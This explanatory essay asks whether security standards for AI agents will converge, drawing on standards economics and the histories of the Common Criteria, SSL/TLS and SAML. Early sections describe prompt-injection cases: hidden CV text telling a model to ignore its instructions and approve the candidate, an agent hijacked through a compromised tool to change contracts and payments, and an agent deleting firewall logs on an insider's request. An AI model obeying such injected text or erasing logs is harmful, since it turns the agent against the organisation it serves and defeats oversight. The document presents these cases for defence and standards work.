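# Will security standards for AI agents converge or split into incompatible regimes?

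## What agent security standards are and what would count as convergence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, programs or other agents. For example, an agent asked to fix a piece of code opens the file, makes the repair, runs the tests and sends the result to the people who maintain the program, whereas a chatbot only explains how to make the repair. Agent security standards set out how to build, connect, operate and check agents so that outsiders cannot turn them against the people they work for. Industry groups, governments and standards bodies have been writing these standards since 2024. The standards may become compatible, or they may split into sets of rules that no single agent can satisfy at once.

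Official definitions of an agent are already similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for public comment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it act at its own discretion. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, shares this core definition but adds memory, outside data sources and a planning routine. It also allows for agents that create sub-agents.

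### Why agents strain existing security

Much of software security consists of keeping instructions separate from data. A web shop's database, for example, should store whatever a customer types into the address field and never run it as a command. For years attackers broke this separation with SQL injection, which means entering database commands into such fields. Programmers now prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass input to the database in a form it cannot run as a command. The large language models at the core of most agents have no such separation. They receive a developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predict what comes next.

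Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model obeys. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. Filters for known attack phrases help little, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. It is better to limit the damage by putting fixed, non-AI constraints on what the system can do and cutting the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

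Standards writers have no fix to prescribe, so they have to specify limits, approvals and records instead, and competent people can reasonably make different choices about those.

An agent also works with someone else's authority. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an organization that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually find and fix the flaw in a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language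 models "inherently confusable", which is a harder problem.

NIST notes that organizations can deploy agents with little to no human oversight. In another of the scenarios from ASD's ACSC, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. An ordinary access check establishes only that the agent may delete files, while a human administrator might have wondered why anyone wanted the logs deleted.

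It is less clear how much of this calls for new standards. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that agents bring novel threats, but that the basic principles of cyber security still apply, with adaptation. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise want organizations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, though they call the relevant standards immature and would confine agents to low-risk tasks. If this view is right, existing audits, certificates and agreements between governments can support agent standards too. If agents turn out to need a security discipline of their own, standards bodies will have no shared base to build on and more room to differ.

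### The documents that people call standards

Northfold, an invented company, sells a coding agent to a bank in the United States, a machine builder in Germany and a retailer in China. The agent reads source code, web pages and bug reports from strangers. It also runs programs and delegates parts of a job to other agents, where delegation means passing limited authority from a person or agent to another agent. All three customers want to know whether the agent is secure, but the "standards" they mention differ greatly in how binding they are.

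Some standards for agents are protocols, which are exact rules for the messages two systems exchange. The main examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) points out that standards bodies typically lack enforcement power and rely on persuasion and on each firm's wish to connect with the rest. That is usually enough for message formats, because a program that breaks the rules fails to connect. It works less well for security, because a server that skips an optional identity check may still connect.

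A risk list names ways systems can go wrong and sometimes ranks them. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. Such a list sets no requirements, so there is nothing to enforce.

A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting which tools an agent may call, and a control list is a published set of controls that an organization can adopt or base an assessment on. A long-established example is NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems in general. A control list gets its force from whoever adopts it. Northfold's management can impose it on the engineers, or the American bank can write it into the contract.

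Government guidance consists of recommendations. In the 2026 guidance, six agencies "strongly recommend" many measures, but the document sets no penalty for companies that don't follow them. But governments are also large customers, and they can make a recommendation a condition of purchase.

A certifiable standard has requirements precise enough for an assessor to say yes or no to whether each is met. Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or self-declaration used to show that a product or organization meets a standard. An outside certification body that does the assessment can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but whether Northfold loses sales without one depends on its customers.

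Finally, some standards are tied to law, which a regulator can enforce with fines or by keeping a product off the market. The best-known form is the European Union's harmonised standard. Once such a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the law. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in some other way that its product complies with the law.

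*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader distinction between hard law, which governments pass, and soft law, such as standards, certifications and codes of conduct. It also separates technical interoperability, where systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where rules are designed to overlap and agree. Northfold could easily have one without the other. Its agent might exchange messages over the same protocol in Frankfurt and Shanghai while regulators in the two places impose conflicting requirements on it.

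### From one text to incompatible regimes

Convergence here means movement toward a single text, mutual recognition, reliable mappings between standards, or standards that fit together as layers. The possible outcomes are listed roughly from best to worst for a company in Northfold's position.

| Outcome | What it means | What Northfold does |
|---|---|---|
| One text | All the authorities use the same standard | Builds one agent to one set of requirements |
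| Mutual recognition | One authority accepts another's certificates without repeating the assessment | Passes one assessment and shows the certificate abroad |
| Mapping, or crosswalk | A table states how each requirement in one document relates to those in another | Reuses its evidence where requirements match and fills the gaps |
| Compatible layers | Standards cover different parts of the system and fit together | Follows several standards, each for its own part of the agent |
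| Duplication | Several standards ask for much the same thing and each demands its own proof | Builds one agent and pays for several assessments |
| Incompatible regimes | No single agent design can meet all the requirements together | Builds separate products or leaves a market |

The order is only rough. Authorities that share a text but each insist on using their own laboratories still make companies repeat tests, and standards that cleanly cover separate layers can serve a company better than a careless mapping between standards.

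The last two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose one authority requires human approval before an agent makes a payment, and another requires it before payments and deletions. Northfold satisfies both authorities by building in both approvals, because the stricter requirement includes the other. Now suppose one authority orders companies to keep full records of every session for a year, and another orders them to delete the same records after thirty days. No design can do both for the same session. Rules conflict only when one requires what another forbids. Cost alone does not create a conflict, though duplication can be expensive enough to keep a small company out of a market.

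The number of documents is therefore poor evidence of incompatibility. Faveri and colleagues call AI governance increasingly fragmented and point to datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American laws and regulations. They are surely right that firms do not know which ones to follow. But Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a typical laptop implements 250 to 500 compatibility standards. In one set of 250, about 44 percent came from industry consortia, 36 percent from accredited standards bodies and 20 percent from individual companies. The laptop still works because those standards mostly govern different parts of it.

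Agent security standards may fare worse, since many of the documents cover the same ground. Counting them doesn't show how much they overlap or whether they conflict, which is what matters. American officials take the risk of fragmentation seriously. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" and stunted adoption if agents prove unreliable or cannot work with one another.

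### Why bodies merge their texts or keep them apart

Economists worked out the basic incentives in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and video players in mind. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models goods that are worth more to each user the more people use them. A customer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is the customer's basic willingness to pay, *y* is the number of users the customer expects the network to have, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network that size, which rises more and more slowly as *y* grows. If two firms' products work together, *y* counts both firms' customers instead of only one firm's.

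Compatibility makes every product more valuable, but it also takes away the advantage of the firm with the most customers. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it and small ones tend to favor it. They also find that firms as a group have less reason to want compatibility than society does, because users keep part of the gain.

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in a bad one. This cannot happen if all firms have complete information and the same preferences. With incomplete information, firms may keep their current standard even when a better one is available, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

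A small game like those Farrell and Simcoe use to introduce the subject illustrates these ideas with two standards bodies, A and B. Each has written a security text and must choose which of the two to use. If both use the same text, each gets 2, and the body that wrote it gets 1 more because its members have already built their products to it. If each keeps its own text, each gets 1. If each uses the other's text, we assume both get nothing. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

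| | B uses A's text | B uses B's text |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's text** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's text** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An outcome is stable if neither body can do better by changing its own choice alone. If both use A's text, B would drop from 2 to 1 by returning to its own text, and A would drop from 3 to 0 by switching to B's. The same holds with the roles reversed when both use B's text, so both merged outcomes are stable. Separation is not stable, because either body can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by adopting the other's text. But each would rather the other moved, and while both hold out, each gets only 1.

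Suppose the value of keeping one's own text rises to 2.5 for both sides. A ministry might want control over the software in its country's banks, or a certification body might depend on audit fees. If both use A's text, B gets 2 but could get 2.5 by leaving, so it leaves. If both use B's text, A leaves for the same reason. Once they are apart, neither wants to join the other, since it would drop from 2.5 to 2. Separation is therefore the only stable outcome, as it is whenever independence is worth more than 2, the value of sharing a text the other side wrote.

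If independence is worth 2.5 to each body, the two together get 5 whether they merge or not. If it is worth between 2 and 2.5, they stay apart even though merging would give them more in total. At 2.25, for example, if A could give B half a point for adopting A's text, each would have 2.5 and both would gain. Katz and Shapiro find that firms, too, agree on a standard more readily when they can share its costs and gains. Standards bodies seldom pay each other in cash, but they can trade chapters of a text. The makers of 56K modems ended their standards war that way, with a compromise protocol that took elements from both camps.

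How much an organization gains by keeping its own standard probably depends on the kind of document. Two agents on different protocols cannot communicate, so a protocol with few users is worth little to its owner. A separate control list loses much less value, because Northfold can follow two lists at once, and the extra work falls mostly on Northfold rather than on the body that publishes the second list. A regulator may value independence more than anything a shared text could offer. If so, protocols should be the easiest to merge and legal requirements the hardest.

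Real standards bodies also have options that the table leaves out. One is to build a gateway, a device or program that connects two incompatible systems. Katz and Shapiro stress that any firm can veto a joint standard, but a single firm can build an adapter. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines. A document that maps one list of security controls to another is also a gateway, and one body can publish it without asking the other. The other body can still refuse to accept it. Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, and Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in each new game.

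The table also leaves out third parties. A government, a dominant company or a large customer can impose a standard on bodies that would never have agreed on one. Film studios, for example, helped to settle the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD. The table leaves out Northfold too, although it pays for every duplicate audit. Unless companies like Northfold have a say in the standards bodies, those bodies do not consider their costs when deciding.

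The hardest omission to repair is time. Katz and Shapiro acknowledge that their model is static and that the subject needs models with many periods. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines what happens when users already own products built to an old standard and can switch only gradually. The first to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, so an industry may keep the old standard too long. It may also switch too quickly, because those who switch don't consider the users they leave stranded on the old system.

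Firms can agree on a standard more easily before they have committed to rival designs. Farrell and Simcoe report that decisions at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, slowed as the internet became a commercial platform. But when standards work starts early, private firms see little reason to contribute technology to a market that does not exist yet.

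## 1983–2025: how national computer security criteria became the Common Criteria

The US Department of Defense was both the author and the main customer of the first influential computer security standard, so the standard did not have to wait for private firms to take an interest. The Department wanted to know how far it could trust commercial computers with classified files. On 15 August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), known as the Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center, the defense body behind the text, the TCSEC became a formal standard in December 1985.

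The Orange Book had seven classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class set out the security functions a product needed, such as logins and audit logs, and how much evidence evaluators needed that those functions worked. Specialists call this evidence, and the confidence it gives, assurance. Because each class fixed the two together, a vendor who wanted a higher assurance grade had to move up a class and usually had to add functions as well. This suited the Pentagon, which mainly wanted to stop secrets from leaking, but it was little use to a telephone company that worried more about its exchanges going down.

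Other governments soon wrote their own criteria. Britain had a memorandum for government systems and a "Green Book" for commercial products, Germany published its criteria in 1989, and France was working on a "Blue-White-Red Book". Canada wrote the Canadian Trusted Computer Product Evaluation Criteria (CTCPEC). According to the Common Criteria website, the CTCPEC derived from the Orange Book, though it graded functions and assurance separately.

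France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain then combined their efforts in *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. They gave three reasons: they could build on one another's experience, industry did not want different criteria in each country, and the basic concepts were the same everywhere. This European merger took place before the transatlantic one began.

### Why the ratings did not match

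Under ITSEC, a company seeking a rating first wrote a security target, a document listing its product's security functions and the threats they should counter. It could define the functions itself or pick one of ten ready-made classes. Evaluators then graded how confident a customer could be that the functions worked correctly, on a separate scale from E0 to E6. They also judged whether the functions suited the threats and how well the product would withstand direct attack. A simple product could therefore earn a very high assurance level, which the Orange Book did not allow.

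ITSEC contains a mapping between the two systems:

| Orange Book class | ITSEC functions | ITSEC assurance |
|---|---|---|
| D | None specified | E0 |
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

An operating system that American evaluators have rated C2 under the Orange Book identifies each user individually, lets users decide who may open their files, and logs what everyone does. ITSEC matches C2 to function class F-C2 and assurance level E2, but only for products designed to pass both evaluations. The E levels grew out of the older European criteria, include requirements that the Orange Book never spelled out, and constrain the way developers work more tightly. A C2 rating alone therefore doesn't show that a product would pass at E2.

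More is lost in the other direction, from ITSEC to the Orange Book. If a European company's system has the same functions and passes evaluation at E4, an Orange Book evaluator can still give it no more than C2, because the B classes require labels marking how secret each file is, and this system has none. The C2 rating doesn't reflect the extra assurance. The Orange Book also has no class corresponding to F-AV, ITSEC's predefined class for systems that must stay available. A smaller mismatch is that C1 requires evidence that the developer tested the product, while E1 makes that evidence optional.

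This was still duplication and not incompatibility, since a careful company could build one product to pass both evaluations.

### Drafting a common text

The Americans first tried to improve on the Orange Book themselves. In January 1993 they released the draft Federal Criteria, which the US government's *CC Documentation* describes as an early attempt to combine the foreign criteria with the Orange Book. At a workshop on the draft, attended by about 128 people, Stuart Katzke of NIST and Robert Scalzi of the National Security Agency (NSA) said the two agencies had decided to write a common text with the Canadians and Europeans. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* lists an editorial board of six people: two from the United States and one each from Canada, France, Germany and Britain.

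The project started in June 1993. The editors passed their drafts to a working group at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which was preparing an international standard on the same subject. From 1994 the ISO group adopted those drafts as its own, so there was no rival international text to reconcile later. Version 1.0 of the Common Criteria came out in January 1996. After trial evaluations and a long public review, the editors revised it extensively and published version 2.0 in May 1998. ISO issued the text as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. The United States gave up its own standard, the Orange Book. The American evaluation program's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)* ruled out new evaluations against it.

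The Common Criteria kept the European separation of functions from assurance, along with the security target. It also adopted the draft Federal Criteria's protection profile, which sets out the requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A government department that buys firewalls can publish a protection profile, and each vendor then writes a security target explaining how its firewall meets the profile. Vendors may also write a security target without a profile, in which case they largely choose what the evaluators will check.

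The Common Criteria have seven ready-made assurance packages, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the evaluators also checked something beyond the package. A higher level means that evaluators verified the vendor's claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure, according to Common Criteria India, the Indian government's certification scheme. Old ratings could carry over into this system fairly easily. The NSA, for example, rewrote C2 as a protection profile and attached EAL3 to it.

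### How one country accepts another's certificates

Even with shared criteria, an agency in Washington may still doubt a laboratory in Paris, so on 5 October 1998 Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed an arrangement to recognize each other's certificates. The Netherlands, another sponsor of the project, temporarily abstained, according to IEEE's *Common Criteria News*. GCN (1998), a trade paper for US government technology staff, expected the deal to replace both the Orange Book and FIPS 140-1, NIST's standard for cryptographic modules. It did replace the Orange Book, but NIST still certifies cryptographic modules separately, under a successor to FIPS 140-1.

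The Common Criteria (2000) arrangement, which included thirteen countries, replaced the first arrangement on 23 May 2000. Suppose, for example, that a German company wanted to sell a firewall to an American agency.

1. The company hires a commercial laboratory in Germany. An accreditation body has already checked the laboratory against international rules for testing laboratories, and the German certification body has licensed it for security evaluations.
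2. The laboratory evaluates the firewall against its security target, using a methodology that all members share. It sends a technical report to the certification body.
3. The certification body, which has monitored the evaluation, issues a certificate and publishes a summary of the results. The German government authorizes the certificate.
4. The American government accepts the certificate as equivalent to one of its own, provided the level is no higher than EAL4. The agency can buy the firewall without a second evaluation.

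A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would break national or European law, or if the product will protect classified information. The arrangement has no legal force, and any member can leave by giving written notice. Countries may also join only as consumers, which accept certificates without issuing any.

The members check one another before and after admission. A new certification body needs the unanimous consent of existing members, who first observe it at work on a trial certification. After that, the arrangement calls for an assessment of each body at least every five years. Members take disputes to a management committee, and if that fails, any of them may stop recognizing the certificates in question. These checks are necessary because evaluators have to use their judgment, since even the most carefully written criteria, in the arrangement's words, "cannot cover every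 eventuality". Mutual recognition therefore requires each government to trust the judgment of foreign experts and to let foreigners inspect the work of its own experts.

### Why members narrowed the arrangement in 2014

By 2012 the members had agreed on a text but not on how to use it. Governments were writing their own protection profiles for the same kinds of product, so vendors could again face several evaluations against similar national requirements. Cisco, the network equipment maker, wanted shared profiles to reduce or eliminate the need to certify the same product separately in different places. Results were also hard to compare, because evaluators in different countries could apply the same level differently.

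The solution was the collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. It specifies the tests as well as the security functions. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) reports that all members supported the idea, but two objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for products evaluated without such a profile. The members kept the limit anyway. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), 26 countries ratified the revised arrangement on 8 September 2014 and gave themselves three years to switch. Members now recognize evaluations up to EAL4 if they follow a collaborative profile and up to EAL2 if they don't. In both cases, they also recognize checks on how the vendor fixes flaws. They accept an EAL4 certificate issued without a collaborative profile only as EAL2.

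Writing the profiles was slow. In *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Helmut Kurth of the testing company atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the arrangement's website, none of them collaborative. Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The group agreed fairly easily on basic functions, but found agreement on assurance "hard to impossible". One country's scheme objected even to evaluators reading the source code of open-source products, arguing that this would make evaluations less comparable. The first collaborative profiles, for disk encryption, network devices and firewalls, came out in February 2015.

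Countries still follow two different practices in issuing certificates. Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* included 1,794 current certificates in 2025 and another 4,519 in its archive. All 186 current American certificates follow protection profiles and carry no assurance level, and so do most Canadian and Japanese ones. France had 407 current certificates, 282 of them at EAL5 or above. Of the 519 certificates at those levels worldwide, 500 came from France, Germany and the Netherlands. The arrangement has never recognized a certificate above EAL4 at its full level, so Europeans must have had some reason other than recognition under it to pay for the extra evaluation.

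### Closer recognition in Europe, none with China

Part of that reason is a separate European agreement, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). SOG-IS (1999) already allowed European governments to recognize one another's certificates. Under SOG-IS (2010), they recognize levels above EAL4 in a few technical domains, chiefly smart cards, where the participating countries have shown that their laboratories can do the work. Smart cards, chips and similar devices account for 708 of the 1,794 current certificates on the Common Criteria list. A smaller group with more shared technical experience could accept more of one another's work than the members of the worldwide arrangement could.

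The European Union has since put this system into law. A January 2024 regulation created the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), explicitly based it on the SOG-IS agreement, and began to apply in February 2025. EU countries must now legally recognize each other's certificates, so recognition no longer depends on each government's goodwill. EUCC certificates still use the same Common Criteria text as certificates issued elsewhere, and sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database lists French EUCC certificates from 2026 next to American ones. The EU has struggled more with cloud certification, where national control was at stake.

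China's case shows that a shared text achieves little if countries don't recognize each other's certificates. China published a national version of ISO/IEC 15408, GB/T 18336, in 2001, but it is not a Common Criteria member, either as a country that issues certificates or as one that only accepts them. A company like Northfold could earn a certificate in Germany and have to start again in China under much the same criteria. China could join only if every existing member consented, and to issue certificates it would also have to let foreign experts observe its certification body at work. Neither side seems likely to agree to this while each regards the other as a security threat.

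Elsewhere the arrangement has kept growing. Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, and half of the members issue certificates. But issuing them takes staff and money. Singapore withdrew in 2015 because it lacked the resources to do the work properly, rejoined a year later as a member that only accepts other members' certificates, and began issuing its own in 2019. New Zealand stopped issuing them in 2021.

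### Do the certificates measure security?

Critics have long complained that certification measures paperwork more than security, and the way evaluators work partly supports them. Under ITSEC, a company seeking a rating was responsible for testing its own product. Above E1, evaluators mainly checked the company's results, which gave companies with good records an advantage. Evaluators did their own testing only to audit those results, fill gaps and look for vulnerabilities.

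Flaws in certified products give more serious grounds for doubt. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched Common Criteria certificates against the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They point out that researchers keep finding critical flaws in products certified at high assurance levels. One such flaw, ROCA, let attackers use a chip's public key to work out the private key that the chip was supposed to keep secret. It was often hard to tell which certified products a flaw affected, because the certification documents did not make clear how products were related. atsec's Kurth compared building new profiles on the existing criteria to building high-rises with "rotten building blocks", and blamed the arrangement for failing to specify the competence that laboratories and certification bodies need.

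Britain, which helped write the Common Criteria, stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre thought product evaluation was becoming less relevant compared with good design and a quick response to threats, and saw little demand from British vendors. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends certified products on its *Common Criteria* page because accredited laboratories have independently verified the vendors' claims. It says that using these products reduces the risk of compromise, but stresses that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

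This is a reasonable defense of certification as a minimum. A flaw in a certified chip does not show that certification is useless, since uncertified chips might be worse. But customers pay extra for high levels because they expect to avoid flaws like ROCA, and on that point the critics are more convincing. Certificates can also become outdated. Since 2019 they have moved to the archive after five years, which is still a long time for software that changes every month.

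### What made the merger possible

The first recognition arrangement came fifteen years after the Orange Book, and ISO's approval came a year after that. Joint drafting took about five of the fifteen years. The editors could work that quickly because the national texts shared their basic concepts. Separating functions from assurance removed the main obstacle, which was structural, and let each country express its old ratings in the new text.

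The governments also found it easier to agree because they merged very little besides the text. Each country that issued certificates kept its own certification body and laboratories, so none lost an institution or its income. Each also kept the right to ignore foreign certificates for classified systems, where it cared most about independence. In the game between two standards bodies, this exemption reduced what a government gave up by sharing.

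The American decision is harder to explain, because Katz and Shapiro would expect the owner of the best-established standard to resist compatibility. But the US government was buying computers, not selling the Orange Book, so it stood to gain from a wider choice of evaluated products at lower cost. The arrangement of 2000 lists both among its aims.

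## 1994–2006: how rival web encryption, login and payment card standards merged

Netscape sold browsers and web servers, so it had more to lose from a common standard than a government that only bought them. In 1994 its engineers began work on Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that an eavesdropper cannot read a shopper's card number. Netscape released the first public version, SSL 2.0, in 1995. It was willing to take SSL to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but apparently hoped to keep control of it. IETF (1995), a record of a meeting that July, includes a proposal for an SSL working group chaired by Netscape's Taher Elgamal, with a mailing list at a Netscape address.

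### Microsoft's answer to SSL

An SSL connection opens with a handshake, in which the browser and server agree on encryption methods and keys and the server proves its identity. In October 1995 Microsoft published a rival protocol, PCT, which kept SSL's basic message format but shortened the handshake and closed several security holes (Benaloh, Lampson and colleagues, 1995, *The Private Communication Technology Protocol*).

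One hole let an attacker who broke a user's weakly encrypted session pose as that user in a strongly encrypted one, where the server might allow more sensitive operations. This was possible because the user's proof of identity did not depend on the strength of the encryption, and American export rules forced many products to use keys short enough to break. PCT tied the proof to the type of encryption. It also used separate keys for encrypting messages and for detecting changes to them, so a product with weak encryption could still protect messages well against tampering.

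A server could support both protocols. The version number is in the same place in the first message of each, and PCT sets its leading bit to one, so the server can tell which protocol a browser is using. The split therefore duplicated work, mainly for the companies that wrote browsers and servers, which had to build and test two protocols for the same job. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, from a handbook on web security, PCT "generally annoyed the rest of the industry", which accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies. But PCT fixed real weaknesses in SSL 2.0, and Netscape fixed some of the same ones in SSL 3.0, released in 1996.

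### How the IETF took over

In March 1996 Microsoft and Netscape surprised other companies by promising to work out a single protocol, but the agreement nearly collapsed within weeks. In April, Microsoft program manager Tom Stephens sent interested companies a discussion draft that added features from PCT to SSL 3.0. His cover letter, reprinted in *Merged Transport Layer Protocol Development* (1996), called the draft a starting point and asked for comments. But Microsoft had not posted the draft to the public mailing lists, and magazines reported it as a new Microsoft standard. Jim Sanders of Tandem Computers complained to Stephens (1996) that such "machinations" did not inspire confidence in the original commitments.

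Netscape rejected the draft. Elgamal (1996) wrote that Microsoft's changes either risked creating security holes or had nothing to do with the task. He argued that the group should start from SSL 3.0 and that Microsoft could propose changes in the open like everyone else.

On 29 May, 27 people met in Palo Alto with the independent cryptographer Bruce Schneier as moderator. The minutes list eight participants from Netscape and three from Microsoft (Stephens, 1996). The group discussed about twenty features one at a time, which was easier than choosing between two companies' texts. They agreed to add better error reporting and room for later extensions, but rejected Microsoft's request to cover datagrams, which are messages sent without guaranteed delivery. They could not agree on password logins, so they asked a Microsoft engineer to write the case for them and a Netscape engineer the case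 against. In June, the IETF's new working group adopted SSL 3.0 as its starting point, according to *Transport Layer Security Working Group Meeting at the 36th IETF* (Treese, 1996).

Netscape's design had won, but the group did not leave it alone. Its editors, Tim Dierks and Christopher Allen, worked for neither company. They started with a draft that was essentially SSL 3.0, and in December 1996 they proposed a short list of changes. According to Thayer and Zamick (1996), in *TLS WG Minutes*, the three main ones were:

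- to replace SSL's method for detecting altered messages with HMAC, the method the IETF was adopting elsewhere
- to remove Fortezza, a proprietary encryption technology whose design was unpublished
- to separate the handshake from the part of the protocol that carries data.

Some members objected that these changes were not minor. Jeff Schiller, the IETF's area director for security, then warned that the IETF could disband a group that made no progress, and the members agreed to go ahead. The group later changed the formula for generating keys as well, and named the protocol Transport Layer Security, or TLS. The new name and the changes were meant to show that the IETF had not simply approved Netscape's product. The changes also required Netscape to update its software along with everyone else.

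Fox (2002), one of Microsoft's representatives in Palo Alto, looked back on the merger in *Internet TAO*. Netscape gave up control of SSL as soon as SSL became an IETF standard, though Fox would have expected Netscape to keep it, based on the economist Hal Varian's analysis of high-technology markets. Fox doesn't fully explain why Netscape did this, but the company lost little, because it made its money from browsers and servers and had already built most of what the standard required. Fox thought the transfer had a drawback, because SSL stopped developing once Netscape had no commercial reason to improve it. Anthropic later transferred MCP, which it had created, to a neutral body too.

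### How old and new software coexisted

TLS 1.0 and SSL 3.0 cannot exchange messages directly, so *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999) included a way for new software to fall back to SSL 3.0. A browser that supports both opens the connection with a message in SSL 3.0 format that gives its version number as 3.1, which means TLS 1.0. A new server answers in TLS, while an old server answers in SSL 3.0 and the browser continues in that protocol. This let websites upgrade without losing visitors who had old browsers.

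This also made rollback attacks possible. Someone who controls the network between a browser and a server can alter their first messages so that each appears to the other to support only SSL 2.0, then exploit that version's weaknesses. To prevent this, Dierks and Allen had browsers that support TLS mark any fallback to SSL 2.0 by setting eight bytes of normally random padding to the value 3 and encrypting them. An old server ignores these bytes, but a server that supports TLS recognizes them and breaks off the connection, because the two sides should have been using the newer protocol. Dierks and Allen acknowledged that this would not stop an attacker who could break the key quickly enough, a realistic worry with the 40-bit keys of the time.

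Software makers were slow to remove old versions because they still worked. Entrust's *SSL vs. TLS* (2019) credits two attacks, POODLE in 2014 and DROWN in 2016, with ending browser support for SSL 2.0 and 3.0. POODLE worked by forcing TLS connections back to SSL 3.0, which was then eighteen years old. Negotiation meant the merger caused users little disruption, but it also kept SSL in use long after TLS, the stronger protocol, was available.

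### Three login standards become one

Businesses had a similar problem with logins. Suppose an engineer at an aircraft maker needs to use a parts supplier's website. With single sign-on, the aircraft maker's server checks the engineer's password and sends the supplier a signed statement, called an assertion, that identifies the engineer. The supplier doesn't have to issue the engineer a separate password.

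By 2001 several vendors sold similar but incompatible products for web login, according to Morgan's slides for a 2006 IETF meeting, *A Brief Survey of Some Related Work*. Their customers wanted the products to work together. The vendors formed a committee at OASIS, a consortium that writes standards for business data, and the committee wrote the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML).

Two other groups then extended SAML. The Liberty Alliance, which grew out of a proposal by Sun Microsystems, wanted an alternative to Passport, Microsoft's central login service. Universities developed Shibboleth, which Internet2 (2005) describes as adding privacy features and a way to start the login from the website a user wants to visit. Because both groups had built on SAML, merging their work mostly meant adding their extensions to SAML itself.

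The legal side took more work. In April 2003, Liberty contributed version 1.1 of its specifications at the committee's request (OASIS, 2003). Liberty soon moved on to version 1.2, which the committee had no right to adapt. Prateek Mishra, a co-chair of the committee who wanted "a single federation framework", suggested asking for version 1.2 too. In November, four people from HP, Sun, RSA Security and Nokia submitted it with the necessary copyright license (Mishra and Philpott, 2003, *Liberty ID-FF 1.2 submission to the SSTC*). All four already belonged to the committee, and Rob Philpott of RSA was its other co-chair, so he was both a sender and a recipient of the submission letter.

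Patents were harder to settle. In *Liberty IPR Issues*, a committee member pointed out that five companies claimed patents on Liberty's work. Two offered free licenses, two promised reasonable terms, and Sony only invited people to get in touch. The member wanted to know what the claims covered before SAML 2.0 went further. The dispute did not stop the merger. OASIS (2005) announced the approval of SAML 2.0 on 14 March 2005, and Morgan's slides describe Liberty's login framework as "just SAML 2.0".

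### How gateways made the remaining split tolerable

IBM, Microsoft, BEA, RSA Security and VeriSign had published a competing specification, WS-Federation, in July 2003. It belonged to a larger family of web services specifications that IBM and Microsoft were developing, so moving to SAML would have meant giving up part of a wider plan. The two specifications were technically similar. Morgan calls WS-Federation's browser login method a "clone" of SAML's, and WS-Federation messages could carry SAML assertions.

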